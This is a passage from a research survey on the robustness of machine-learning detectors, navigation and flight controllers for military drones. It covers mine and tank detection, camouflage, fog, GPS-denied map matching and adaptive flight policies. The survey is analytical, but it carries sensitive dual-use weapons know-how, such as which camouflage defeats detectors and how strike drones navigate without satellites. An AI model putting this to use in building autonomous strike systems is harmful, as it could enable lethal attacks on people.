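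One common extended test uses training images taken 17 degrees below the horizontal and test images taken at 30 degrees. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow about 8 metres long at 17 degrees and 4 metres long at 30, and its brightest reflections change too. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) calls it well known that such images are harder to classify. A network in *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) still recognised more than 94 percent of the vehicles at 30 degrees. It did worst on the T-72, where the test images showed a different individual tank as well as a different angle. That score may overstate the network's ability, because researchers had been developing methods on the same public images for over two decades. Researchers have also invented so many versions of the standard and extended conditions that *Automatic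 Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, considers scores from different papers directly comparable only on shared subsets of targets.

### Mine detectors moved from Italy to the United States

*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026), one of the broadest recent comparisons of detectors, tested 35 detector configurations from nine families on finding landmines lying on the ground. It used 33,771 colour images, some of which show one or more inert or replica mines of two small types, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish". A ground robot carried the camera, so the images resemble, at best, those from a drone flying very low.

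The detectors were trained on 22,756 images from Italy. The in-distribution test used 3,743 Italian images from separate video folders, and the out-of-distribution test used 4,436 images from the United States. The American images differ in terrain, vegetation, slope, camera angle and distance, and some of the mines differ in size or colour.

All 35 configurations scored lower on the American images than on the Italian ones. YOLOv12-Small had the highest in-distribution mAP, 0.908 with a required overlap of 50 percent. The highest out-of-distribution score was 0.799, from a different model. These two scores differ by 0.109, but YOLOv12-Small's own score fell by four times as much.

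| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, US | Loss | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.438 | 0.847 | 0.397 | 401 |
| YOLO26-Nano | 0.874 | 0.235 | 0.639 | 0.785 | 0.194 | 639 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.601 | 0.702 | 0.184 | 110 |
| D-FINE-Large | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.208 | 0.726 | 0.537 | 171 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.119 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 52 |
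| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.081 | 0.805 | 0.675 | 22 |

RF-DETR-Large, whose recall fell least, still missed about one mine in three in the United States, compared with one in five in Italy. The researchers chose the confidence threshold for the recall figures using Italian images, as a developer without American data would have to do.

The two test sets also differ in how often mines appear, with a mine in about 27 percent of the Italian images and 81 percent of the American ones. This label shift favours the American scores. Precision and mAP would probably have fallen further if the American set had the same share of empty images as the Italian one, so recall is the safer figure to compare.

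The detectors that kept most of their accuracy were also slow. Lekhak and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and even there RF-DETR-Large processed only 22 images a second, too few to keep up with video at 30 frames a second. YOLOv12-Small was 18 times as fast. A designer working with a $70 module would have strong reasons to pick YOLOv12-Small, and a test on familiar footage would seem to confirm the choice.

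Each configuration was trained only once, with the same random seed. Work by D'Amour and colleagues suggests that a different seed could change the exact order of the detectors. The 0.799 is also the highest of 35 results on one set of images, so it is probably partly due to luck. The gap between YOLOv12-Small and RF-DETR-Large is probably too large for chance to explain all of it.

### A benchmark with swapped labels

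Detectors appeared to fail almost completely on the American images, which come from an older version of the dataset. Five sizes of YOLOv8, trained and tested with the original labels, had an average mAP of 0.694 in Italy and only 0.101 in the United States. Lekhak and colleagues checked the files and found that the Italian labels used 0 for the butterfly mine and 1 for the starfish, while the American labels used the reverse. As a result, a detector that found a butterfly mine in the American images and named it correctly received no credit.

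The researchers swapped the American class numbers back and rescored the same predictions. The average score rose from 0.101 to 0.350, so part of the apparent failure to cope with new conditions came from an error in the benchmark.

Other mistakes in the labels had the opposite effect. Many Italian images had unmarked mines, or boxes that remained after the mine had left the picture. When the team scored the old Italian labels as if they were a detector's output, the labels had 62 percent precision and 51 percent recall. After the team relabelled everything by hand and retrained the five models, the Italian average rose to 0.875 and the American average to 0.429.

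The measured loss was 0.593 with the original labels, 0.344 after correcting the class numbers, and 0.446 after the full correction, about three quarters of the original loss. The swapped class numbers had exaggerated the loss, while poor Italian labels had hidden some of it by lowering the in-distribution score. A near-zero score in new conditions is a reason to check the labels first, particularly where two teams recorded the two halves of a dataset.

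In an older study, summarised by Lekhak and colleagues, Baur and colleagues (2020, 2021) trained a Faster R-CNN detector to find butterfly mines in drone images. Its accuracy was 99.3 percent on a partly withheld test set and 71.5 percent on a completely withheld one, which shows how much reported accuracy can depend on how strictly the developer separates test images from training images. The study used only 183 image crops, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but performance also fell in the larger study. The detector also did worse when soil or plants covered part of a mine.

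### Military vehicles from the air and under camouflage

Armies release little labelled footage of their vehicles, so public tests on them are rare. STORE, a European defence project, recorded its own footage of vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-62 and T-72. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of ready-made detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 of the STORE videos. The footage is not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, not distinguish a tank from a van.

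The best detector trained only on everyday photographs reached an average precision of 0.187 on the aerial images. The researchers then trained the detectors further on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities, and the best aerial score rose to 0.271. This training made the detectors worse on ground-level images. One version of RT-DETR, for example, improved from 0.175 to 0.271 on aerial images but fell from 0.269 to 0.189 on ground-level images.

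Detectors performed worst on small objects, which Liezenga and colleagues defined as those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. On small objects seen from the air, no detector reached a precision score of 0.10, averaged over ten overlap requirements from 50 to 95 percent. With a 90-degree lens and an image 640 pixels wide, a six-metre vehicle counts as small beyond about 60 metres, which includes most of a drone's final approach.

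These scores do not measure how much accuracy the detectors lost to distribution shift. None of the detectors trained on military footage from STORE, so their potential scores under familiar conditions are unknown, and small targets are difficult to detect even under those conditions. The scoring is also strict in a way that may not matter for a strike. The human labellers included a tank's gun barrel in the box, but detectors trained on civilian vehicles often left it out. Seen from the side, a T-72's hull takes up about 7 of its 9.5 metres, so a box around the hull alone overlaps the labelled box by about 74 percent. That box would count as correct at only five of the ten overlap thresholds, but a drone that steered towards it would still hit the tank.

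The effect of snow cannot be isolated with this dataset either, because viewpoint and weather changed together. All the aerial images in the test come from Fontevraud in France, and all the ground images come from near Kongsberg in Norway, where the snowy footage was taken.

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) found that camouflage reduced a detector's accuracy. The team further trained GroundingDINO, a general-purpose detector pretrained on large image collections, on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mAP, averaged over the ten overlap requirements, was 0.866 on 190 new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 0.568 on 303 photographs of the same types under real camouflage. The standard deviation across three training runs was about two points.

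Branches and other foliage lowered the score to 0.541, and nets lowered it to 0.604. The score was 0.754 with multi-spectral coverings, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The researchers suggest that foliage and nets break up the vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral coverings mostly change its surface. But they had pictures of multi-spectral camouflage for only four of the seven vehicle types in the comparison, so the mix of vehicles may explain part of the difference.

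The photographs are close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles usually remain easy to see, so most of the loss comes from confusing similar types, such as two self-propelled howitzers, and less from failing to find the vehicle. A drone that attacks any armoured vehicle in an area might be affected less than these figures suggest, but one that has to distinguish a friendly Leopard 2 from an enemy T-90 depends on the details that the nets hide. Camouflage could also prevent detection altogether at several hundred metres, where the vehicle covers a few pixels, but close-ups cannot test this.

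### Steeper views, bad weather and other sensors

A drone's viewing angle changes as it approaches its target. From a height of 100 metres, a target 300 metres away horizontally lies 18 degrees below the horizon, and one 100 metres away lies 45 degrees below. If the training footage came mainly from long-range observation, an attacking drone will view its target from unfamiliar angles during the final approach, when detection matters most.

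*UAV-OVO* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect better than most tests. Models learned to recognise 155 human actions from 13,872 drone videos, filmed with the camera pointing up to 30 degrees below the horizon. One test set of 3,100 videos covered the same range, and another of the same size covered angles steeper than 40 degrees. The researchers left out the angles in between to keep the two groups distinct, and included the same number of videos of each action in both test sets, which rules out label shift between them.

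The accuracy of MViTv2-B, the strongest standard model, fell from 66.5 percent at familiar angles to 33.9 percent at steeper ones. X3D-M, which did best at familiar angles, fell from 68.5 to 25.5 percent. FAR, a method designed for aerial video, fell from 54.6 to 13.4 percent. A model's accuracy at angles between 30 and 40 degrees lay between its scores on the two test sets, as expected if the angle caused the drop.

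The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of viewing angle. The team had too few steep videos and added 981, nearly all from a different drone, so almost a third of the steep test set also has a new camera and new backgrounds. A neural network estimated the angles from the pictures because the original recordings lacked them. A person's actions may also be harder to recognise from above than a vehicle is, since the view hides the legs and compresses most movements. The test supports the claim that a change of angle alone can make recognition much worse, but the size of the effect could be quite different for vehicles.

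Tests in fog are scarce, even though fog matters in combat. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes object detection from drones in bad weather as largely unexplored. Ground cameras that watch for drones have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that developers build and test most of these systems in clear air.

Fog is unusual because its effect depends strongly on distance. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of it remains. With a visibility of 500 metres, a vehicle keeps about 55 percent of its contrast at 100 metres and 17 percent at 300. A detector might therefore fail when the pilot wants to lock on, but work again as the drone gets closer. Testers would miss this if they gave a single score for fog without varying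 the distance.

Some datasets have images labelled by condition. *Language-guided Learning for Object Detection Tackling Multiple Variations in Aerial Images* (2025) divides the test images of UAVDT, a collection of drone footage, into nine overlapping groups: day, night and fog, three altitudes and three viewing angles. In one example of severe fog, its baseline detector did not capture the objects properly. Comparing results across the groups shows which conditions are difficult. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would also have to train a second version of the detector without the foggy images and compare the two.

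Moving from day to night usually changes the sensor as well as the light. Thermal cameras work without daylight, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports substantial shifts within and between infrared drone datasets, due to differences in place, time of day, altitude, weather and sensor. For example, a warm engine stands out against cold ground at dawn but may be indistinguishable from ground that the sun has heated all day.

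In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on greyscale, thermal and night-vision variants they created from a military drone dataset. This is an easy way to cover more conditions, but an ordinary photograph recoloured to look thermal contains no heat measurements, so it cannot show which engine has been running. Good results on such images are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform with a real thermal camera.

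The test closest to actual fighting uses sound. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) trained models to detect small drones from the recordings of ground microphones. The training recordings came from field tests away from combat. The final test recordings came from combat zones in Ukraine the following spring, at locations not in the training data. A baseline reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 55.4 percent, and the team's improved method reached 78.6 percent. Both scores come from the combat recordings, so they do not measure how much performance dropped between field tests and combat.

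The analysis of the recordings is more informative about the shift itself. In the features the models used, the drones sounded almost the same in winter and spring, but the background noise at the front clearly differed. The microphones also affected the recordings, and a classifier could tell almost perfectly which of two types had made a noise recording. An image detector that learns the background along with the target could have similar trouble.

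### Larger and general-purpose models

A general-purpose vision model learns from a large, varied collection of images before a developer adapts it to a particular task. Those images probably include snow, fog and steep views in some form, so one might expect the model to lose less performance under shift. The best evidence for this is RF-DETR-Large, which builds on one such model, DINOv2, and lost only 8 points in the mine test.

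Other results weaken the case that broad pretraining makes a detector robust. RF-DETR-Base, which uses a smaller DINOv2 network, fell from 0.848 to 0.600. Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design without a foundation model, lost about half as much. YOLO-World, pretrained to find objects from written descriptions, lost between 38 and 47 points depending on its size. GroundingDINO, which also had broad pretraining, lost 30 points to camouflage. Lekhak and colleagues point out that their comparison does not show which part of a detector's design made it robust.

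General-purpose detectors used without further training do poorly on unusual images. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested vehicle detection in aerial images of new regions, using new datasets from Utah and New Zealand. The adapted detector outperformed detectors trained only on the original regions by 4 to 23 percent, and general-purpose detectors that accept any class of object by more than 50 percent. Training on aerial images from other regions therefore helped more than broad pretraining alone.

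How much a developer changes a pretrained model may also matter. Xia and colleagues varied the number of parameters that training could adjust. When they raised it from the lowest setting to eight times as many, accuracy rose from 60.6 to 67.1 percent at familiar angles but fell from 37.2 to 35.6 percent at steep ones. The differences are small and come from a model with an additional correction at test time, but they fit the idea that training on a narrow set of views can overwrite useful things the model learned in pretraining.

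Results on detector size are mixed. In the test by Liezenga and colleagues, larger detectors generally did better on the military images. In the mine test, the largest version of a detector was often not the most robust, and Lekhak and colleagues conclude that size is not a reliable predictor. Averaged over four generations of YOLO, however, their results show that small models fall further behind large ones in new conditions, which matters for drones. The smallest versions, called Nano, scored 0.87 on familiar images from Italy and 0.34 in new conditions in the United States, while the Large versions scored 0.89 and 0.47. Versions bigger than Large did no better on average.

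Rankings also changed from one test to another. The RT-DETR family scored highest on the military images, but its two versions in the mine test lost about 60 points each, more than almost any other detector. The tests used different versions and training, so the results are compatible, but a buyer cannot treat a detector's robustness in one published test as a general property of its design.

### Compression for a small computer

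Developers can compress a larger model to fit on a cheap board. Quantisation does this by storing the network's numbers with fewer bits. Using 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals, for example, cuts the memory needed for those numbers to a quarter and usually speeds up the calculation.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Developers commonly choose the range these values cover for the signals inside the network by running sample images through it. If the signals in one layer range from 0 to 6 on clear days, each step is about 0.024. In fog, the signals might range only from 0 to 0.3, which leaves about 13 steps to tell a faint vehicle from its background. With a new camera, they might reach 9, and the compressed network would reduce everything above 6 to 6. The original network has neither problem, but the two would behave almost identically on images like the samples.

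*Recti-Q* (2026), a study of compressed vision models for robots, found that quantised models lost robustness under shift even where they kept their accuracy on clean images. It also warns that unstable boxes and tracks can disturb the motion planning that depends on them. On a drone, a box that jumps between frames would make the line of sight appear to rotate, and the guidance rule would steer to follow that false motion. The size of this effect on military targets is unclear, since the study concerns robots in general. A developer can still guard against it by stress-testing the compressed model that will fly, because results for the original may not carry over.

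### Replicas, few sites and no opponent

Safety and secrecy limit what researchers can photograph. The mines in SULAND_v2 are inert or fake, and the dataset has few of the weathered, damaged or half-buried mines found in a real minefield. The tanks in the STORE videos stood or drove on test sites. None of these vehicle datasets was built to include burning vehicles, smoke or debris from earlier strikes, all of which a detector would meet at the front.

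The number of images also overstates how many new settings a test covers. The 4,436 American mine images come from only ten video folders and test a single move from one country to another. Terrain, plants, light and camera angle all changed at once, so a developer cannot tell from the results which of them to prepare for. Lekhak and colleagues call for test sets that vary one condition at a time.

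The rate of successful strikes is difficult to estimate from scores on single images. Suppose a detector finds 40 percent of targets in any one frame. If its misses were independent from frame to frame, it would find a target at least once in ten frames 99.4 percent of the time. But if it misses a vehicle because a net covers it, it may miss it in all ten. Recall per image is the same in both cases. The results of these tests don't include how often a drone would have kept its lock until impact.

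No one in these tests reacted to the detectors either. The crews who hung the camouflage nets in the photographs were hiding from people and sensors in general, and no one rearranged the nets based on which vehicles the model had missed.

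## Controlled tests of learned navigation and flight control

Researchers mostly test navigation and flight control separately, and flight control has so far coped better with unfamiliar conditions.

### How visual-inertial odometry drifts

Visual-inertial odometry estimates movement from a camera and an inertial measurement unit, which contains small sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. On their own, the motion sensors are useful only briefly. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the estimated position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

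The camera slows this growth. The software picks out distinctive points in the picture, such as the corner of a roof, follows them from frame to frame and calculates how the camera moved. A single camera cannot measure the scale of the movement, because a short flight near the ground and a longer one higher up can produce the same pictures. The motion sensors supply the scale, and the software uses the pictures to estimate the sensors' constant errors.

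Small errors remain, and they accumulate because each new position estimate builds on the last one. A scale error of 2 percent puts the estimate 200 metres off after 10 kilometres, and a heading error of one degree puts it about 175 metres off. Odometry software can remove drift when the drone returns to a place it has already filmed, but a one-way strike drone seldom does.

Visual odometry gets harder as a drone flies higher. Suppose a drone with a 90-degree lens and pictures 640 pixels wide moves forward by one metre. The ground below shifts by about 11 pixels in the picture if the drone is 30 metres up, but by only about one pixel at 300 metres. A measurement error of half a pixel is about 5 percent of that shift at 30 metres and almost half of it at 300 metres. The software can compare pictures taken further apart, but it then has to rely on the motion sensors for longer between pictures.

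Skydio's extension of its method from 30 to 300 metres would therefore be a large improvement, but the company's account to CSIS includes no drift figures or failure rates. The drone, the X10D, has six navigation cameras that each cover more than 200 degrees, so the result may not apply to a cheap strike drone with one camera. On its website, Skydio claims odometry at heights of "up to several kilometers", but as of April 2025 a Skydio manual gave an altitude limit of 50 metres when satellite reception is weak. These figures may refer to different models or flight modes, and none comes with a position error.

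### Matching the ground to stored imagery

Map matching can remove drift because the stored satellite imagery has known coordinates. *NGPS* (Sharma, 2026) describes one such system. The software predicts the drone's current position from its last position and speed, then cuts out a patch of satellite imagery about 90 metres across. One neural network picks out distinctive points in the patch and in the camera picture, and another pairs them up. If there are at least 20 confident pairs, a geometric step finds the shift, rotation and scale that fit most of them and ignores the rest. This gives the map position of the centre of the camera picture.

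Each successful match gives a new position measurement, so earlier errors stop accumulating. Matches arrive once or twice a second, and odometry fills the gaps. The software gives a match less weight if few pairs fit, if they fit loosely or if the network's confidence is low. The best possible match counts 64 times as much as the worst. This weighting helps with blurred or ambiguous images, but not when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong match between one field and a similar field beside it.

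Sharma flew a six-rotor drone on five routes of roughly 1.2 to 3 kilometres and compared its position estimates with satellite positions accurate to 2 centimetres. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, an average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Route | Height | Error, odometry alone | Error, with map matching | Failed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City rooftops | 100 m | 8.1 m | 1.8 m | 7.6% |
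| Suburb | 80 m | 9.7 m | 1.9 m | 9.2% |
| Farmland | 60 m | 15.3 m | 2.7 m | 16.4% |
| Mixed terrain | 100 m | 8.9 m | 2.1 m | 10.3% |
| City and mixed | 150 m | 11.2 m | 6.0 m | 21.7% |

Farmland was hard for odometry because its texture repeats, and the farmland route also had more failed matches than the other low routes. At 150 metres the corrected error was about three times as large as at 80 or 100 metres. Sharma attributes this to the coarser detail in pictures from that height, but only one flight was made at 150 metres, and it also differed from the others in speed and terrain.

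The failure rate depends partly on how confident the software must be to accept a pair. When Sharma lowered the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, failures fell from 13 percent to about 3 percent, but the overall position error rose from 2.9 to 3.7 metres because the software accepted more wrong pairs. A failure rate reported without the position error can therefore make the navigation look better than it is.

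The flights were also slow, at 2 to 4 metres a second. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 10 to 20 metres between matches. If matching fails long enough to put the predicted position more than about 45 metres off, the patch of satellite imagery no longer includes the ground directly below the drone, and the software may not recover.

### Snow, darkness and weather

Satellites photograph the same fields in every season, so developers can train a network to match summer pictures to winter ones. *Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs* (2021) did this with satellite pictures alone. The paper reports faster and more accurate positioning than with six other methods in simulated flights with strong seasonal changes. The researchers also located a real drone.

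*LSVL* (2022) tested software on a harder task, finding a drone on a map of up to 100 square kilometres without a starting position or heading. Even when the drone's pictures and the map came from opposite seasons, the position error fell to between 12.6 and 18.7 metres after about 23 to 44 updates. That is accurate enough to reach a target area. From a height of 100 metres, a 90-degree lens shows 200 metres of ground, so a target 19 metres from its expected place is well inside the picture. An occasional match to the wrong village would do far more harm, and an average error may not show how often that happens.

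An ordinary camera records too little detail at night, so researchers match thermal images to daytime satellite imagery to locate a drone. *Structure-Aware Matching for Robust UAV Thermal-to-Satellite Geo-Localization* (2026) relies on structures that look similar in both. For example, a road's outline can stay the same even if the road is bright in one image and dark in the other.

Most weather tests use altered photographs. The software receives a drone picture and must choose the satellite picture of the same place. *Skypart* (2026) adds fog, rain, snow, darkness and other effects to the drone pictures but leaves the satellite pictures unchanged. It calls accuracy on clean pictures a weak proxy for a flight through fog at dusk. In a similar test, the method in *Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* (2026) chose correctly more often than comparable methods in eight of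 nine conditions, without training on weather. Fog combined with snow remained difficult. *PiLoT v2* (2026) reports stable results on computer-generated flights over cities in rain, in fog and at night.

An image filter can hide the ground, but it does not reproduce how settled snow covers the edges of fields and roads. The tests are also hard to compare. According to *ReLATE* (2026), robustness studies use different assumptions and procedures, and some cover only a few conditions or a single dataset.

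### Low flight over unfamiliar ground

An aerial picture resembles a satellite picture only when taken from high enough, which Sharma puts at about 40 metres for his system. Below that, walls and the sides of trees fill more of the view. Height also changes the scale, because a picture taken straight down covers a width of ground proportional to the height. *Altitude-Adaptive UAV-to-Map Image Matching for Aerial Geo-Localization* (2026) tests matching on real flights over Chinese farmland at 100 to 650 metres, a range over which the visible width grows six and a half times. FPV drones often fly much lower than any of these heights.

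*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a German competition for low-flying drones. The drones had to follow a 9-kilometre course over an airbase in Bavaria, below 25 metres and without satellite navigation. The organisers banned reconnaissance flights and gave out the waypoints on a paper map 30 minutes before the start. Only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres. Some teams tried matching camera pictures to satellite imagery, which was highly unreliable at that height.

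The winners used a laser scanner to measure the height of nearby objects and matched the result to a public height map. They kept only height steps of more than 5 metres, which mark buildings and trees, and discarded fences, bushes and vehicles. In one forest flight of 1,256 metres, this correction reduced the error from 53 metres with odometry alone to 7 metres. In two of the six competition flights, the correction did not help, and the error rose from 8 to 9 metres and from 9 to 11. Differences that small may not be meaningful, because the team had to reconstruct the true path by hand from landmarks. Over open fields, where there was nothing tall to match, the drone relied mostly on odometry.

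Drift increased sharply when the mounting that shielded the motion sensors from vibration failed, and the compass was at times wrong by up to 30 degrees. The longest flight covered 1,371 metres of the 9-kilometre course. Low batteries and hardware faults, not drift, ended the flights of more than a kilometre.

### Destroyed buildings and cratered fields

None of these experiments compared navigation over the same place before and after it was destroyed. Sharma names outdated imagery as a weakness of map matching but did not measure its effect. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026), which maps a model's errors across four cities. Errors were smaller in some low-rise districts with plenty of fine detail. The paper links differences in where large errors occurred to lighting, the distortion of tall buildings, and changes in objects on the ground.

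A rough calculation suggests that map matching could still work after considerable damage. Sharma's network found 124 confident pairs of points on average. If shelling removed 80 percent of them at random, about 25 would remain, still more than the required 20. If it removed 90 percent, about 12 would remain and the match would fail. But real damage isn't random, and it may destroy every building in a district and leave crater rims that the network pairs with the wrong features. The height-map method would have similar trouble where artillery had felled trees and flattened houses.

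A recent satellite image is the most direct remedy, if an army can get one and load it before take-off. The problem already matters in practice. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that Ukrainian drones match terrain on short flights and on strikes deep inside Russia.

### Training a flight policy in simulation

Developers train flight policies in simulators because the policies need long practice, including crashes. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out commands, receives a score for the resulting flight and adjusts its weights to improve that score. The simulator never matches the real aircraft exactly, so developers vary its physics at random, for example by making some simulated drones heavier or their motors slower. A policy that can fly all these versions will probably fly the real drone too, if the real drone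 falls within the simulated range.

This technique, called domain randomisation, covers only the variation its designers thought of. If they vary the drone's mass from one to two kilograms but always keep the load centred, the policy gets no practice with a warhead that hangs to one side, however many flights they simulate. They may also vary the right property but over too narrow a range.

Very wide training ranges also tend to make policies too cautious. If thrust is proportional to throttle, a drone whose maximum thrust is twice its weight hovers at half throttle, while one whose maximum is five times its weight accelerates upwards at one and a half times gravity. A policy that receives only the current position and motion cannot distinguish the two at the start, so training favours a cautious compromise. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors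 via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting policies as overly conservative. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) adds that such policies usually stay fixed after deployment, even though flight conditions keep changing.

### Neural-Fly in unfamiliar wind

An influential earlier experiment tested a real drone instead of a simulated one and updated part of its controller during flight. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) flew a 2.6-kilogram quadcopter for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from 0 to 6.1 metres a second. They used these 12 minutes of data to train a network to produce a small set of force patterns common to all six wind speeds.

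In flight, the controller multiplies each pattern by a coefficient and adds up the results to predict the force of the air on the drone. It adjusts only the coefficients, not the network, based on how far the drone is from its path and how wrong the force predictions have been. These calculations are fast enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card.

The team then had the drone fly figures of eight in a wind tunnel at wind speeds of up to 12.1 metres a second. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the strongest test wind pushed about four times as hard as the strongest training wind. The table compares Neural-Fly with INDI, a hand-designed method that estimates the disturbing force without a trained model.

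| Wind speed | Mean error, INDI | Mean error, Neural-Fly | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 6.3 cm | 2.9 cm | 54% |
| 4.2 m/s | 5.9 cm | 3.7 cm | 37% |
| 8.5 m/s | 8.2 cm | 5.3 cm | 35% |
| 12.1 m/s | 10.1 cm | 8.7 cm | 14% |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s | 10.3 cm | 6.9 cm | 33% |

Neural-Fly's error tripled between still air and the strongest wind, but the controller did not fail suddenly outside its training range. Its advantage over INDI shrank from 54 to 14 percent, so the learned patterns helped less in a wind far stronger than any in the training data. A network trained on flights of a different, 1.4-kilogram drone did almost as well, with errors at most about a centimetre larger.

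These results come from a hall where 12 infrared cameras measured the drone's position to within about a centimetre. In outdoor flights with satellite positioning and a breeze of up to 17 km/h, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres, about twice the error in a similar wind indoors. O'Connell and colleagues explain that less precise position estimates also make the force estimates less precise.

### RAPTOR, one policy for many quadcopters

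Neural-Fly adapts to wind on a known type of aircraft, whereas *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) aims for a single policy that can fly almost any quadcopter without retraining. The researchers simulated 1,000 quadcopters with different masses, sizes, thrust curves and motor delays, and trained a separate "teacher" policy for each. A "student" policy then learned to copy all the teachers. As in DAgger, the student trained on its own flights to limit compounding errors.

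The student received no description of the aircraft. Its network keeps a short internal record of past commands and measurements, from which it can infer how the aircraft responds. To check this, the researchers used a linear formula to estimate the aircraft's ratio of maximum thrust to weight from the record. The formula accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in that ratio. The policy has only 2,084 parameters, few enough for the small processor in a flight controller.

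The team tested RAPTOR on ten real quadcopters weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. On a figure of eight lasting 5.5 seconds, the average error was 20 centimetres. On one small model, RAPTOR's error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy trained specifically for that aircraft. Outdoors, a larger quadcopter flew in gusts of up to 10 metres a second. It could follow a path with 600 grams of added water bottles and hover with 1.2 kilograms. The policy also recovered after someone hit the drone hard enough to tilt it by more than 90 degrees.

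Two omissions from the simulation had very different effects. Each simulated quadcopter had four identical propellers, yet the real drone still flew well when the researchers replaced one, two or three of its two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones. The simulation also left out measurement delays. The policy made some of the real drones bob up and down, and the researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the speed measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. A developer could hardly have predicted from the simulation alone which omission would cause trouble.

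Performance also declined outside the randomised range. In training, the maximum thrust-to-weight ratio was at most five. A simulated racing drone with a ratio of 12 stayed under control but had a large height error. Most of the disturbance tests are video demonstrations and do not give a crash rate over many attempts. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) provides some independent support, as it describes using the same policy on another team's drone without retraining.

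### Damaged propellers, changed payloads and new obstacles

*MAVEN* (2026) simulates the loss of thrust from a damaged propeller on a 330-gram quadcopter. A policy trained with random thrust losses of up to 50 percent failed when the fault became too severe. A policy that inferred the fault from recent flight data coped with losses of up to 60 percent. This supports adapting to each fault over using one compromise for all faults, but only in simulation. A real chipped propeller also shakes the aircraft, and the Bavarian competition showed that vibration can disrupt odometry. The closest real test is RAPTOR's use of mixed propellers, although all of them were intact.

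There is more evidence from real flights on changed payloads. Saj and colleagues flew a palm-sized quadcopter with added mass, lopsided loads and loads swinging from a line. Their controller estimates the extra forces from recent movements and commands, after a calibration that needs only seconds of flight data. The drone followed its path much more precisely with this controller than with the others they tested. Tests with a swinging load on a palm-sized drone are a limited guide to how a 10-inch quadcopter with a warhead would fly, because the larger aircraft has different motors and responds more slowly.

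New obstacle layouts are a separate problem, because a controller can follow a path perfectly and still hit a tree that the path runs through. Neural-Fly flew through narrow gates, but along paths planned for those gates. Eschmann and colleagues note that racing policies, some of which have beaten human pilots, commonly fit one track and need full retraining when the surroundings change. The winning drone in Bavaria handled unfamiliar trees and buildings without a learned flight policy. Its laser scanner updated a map of the surrounding 60 by 60 metres ten times a second, and conventional software planned a clear path through it. The map's limited size restricted the drone's speed. A cheap strike drone without a laser scanner would have to detect branches and wires with its camera.

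### Why flight control is nearer to being solved

Learned flight control has worked on ten different aircraft, with unfamiliar loads and in winds twice as strong as those in training. Navigation still fails over plain fields and at low altitude, and its performance over destroyed ground is largely unmeasured. One reason for the difference is that a new payload makes the aircraft move differently than expected within a fraction of a second, so an adaptive controller can measure the error and correct for it. Navigation software cannot detect drift in its estimated position until it recognises a known place. A quadcopter also has only a few main physical properties, while the ground can change its appearance in many ways.

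*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that rights a fallen quadcopter and brings it to a hover. The policy worked on a real drone without further training. The largest difference between simulation and reality was in how far the drone drifted sideways. The paper attributes this mainly to the optical-flow sensor, which measures movement over the ground and can become very unreliable.

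The control results also provide only limited evidence about combat. Most of the flights took place in laboratories, and the rest in airspace where nobody was jamming signals or shooting. RAPTOR depends heavily on accurate speed measurements, which a motion-capture system supplied in many of the indoor tests. Near the front, a drone without satellite navigation would have to estimate its speed by odometry, so smoke or a featureless field could degrade its control as well as its position estimate.

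## Experiments in which an opponent tries to fool the system

Experiments with an opponent come closer to a model's worst-case performance than tests in fog or snow do, because the opponent looks for the model's weaknesses. How close they come depends on what the opponent knows and how many attempts it gets.

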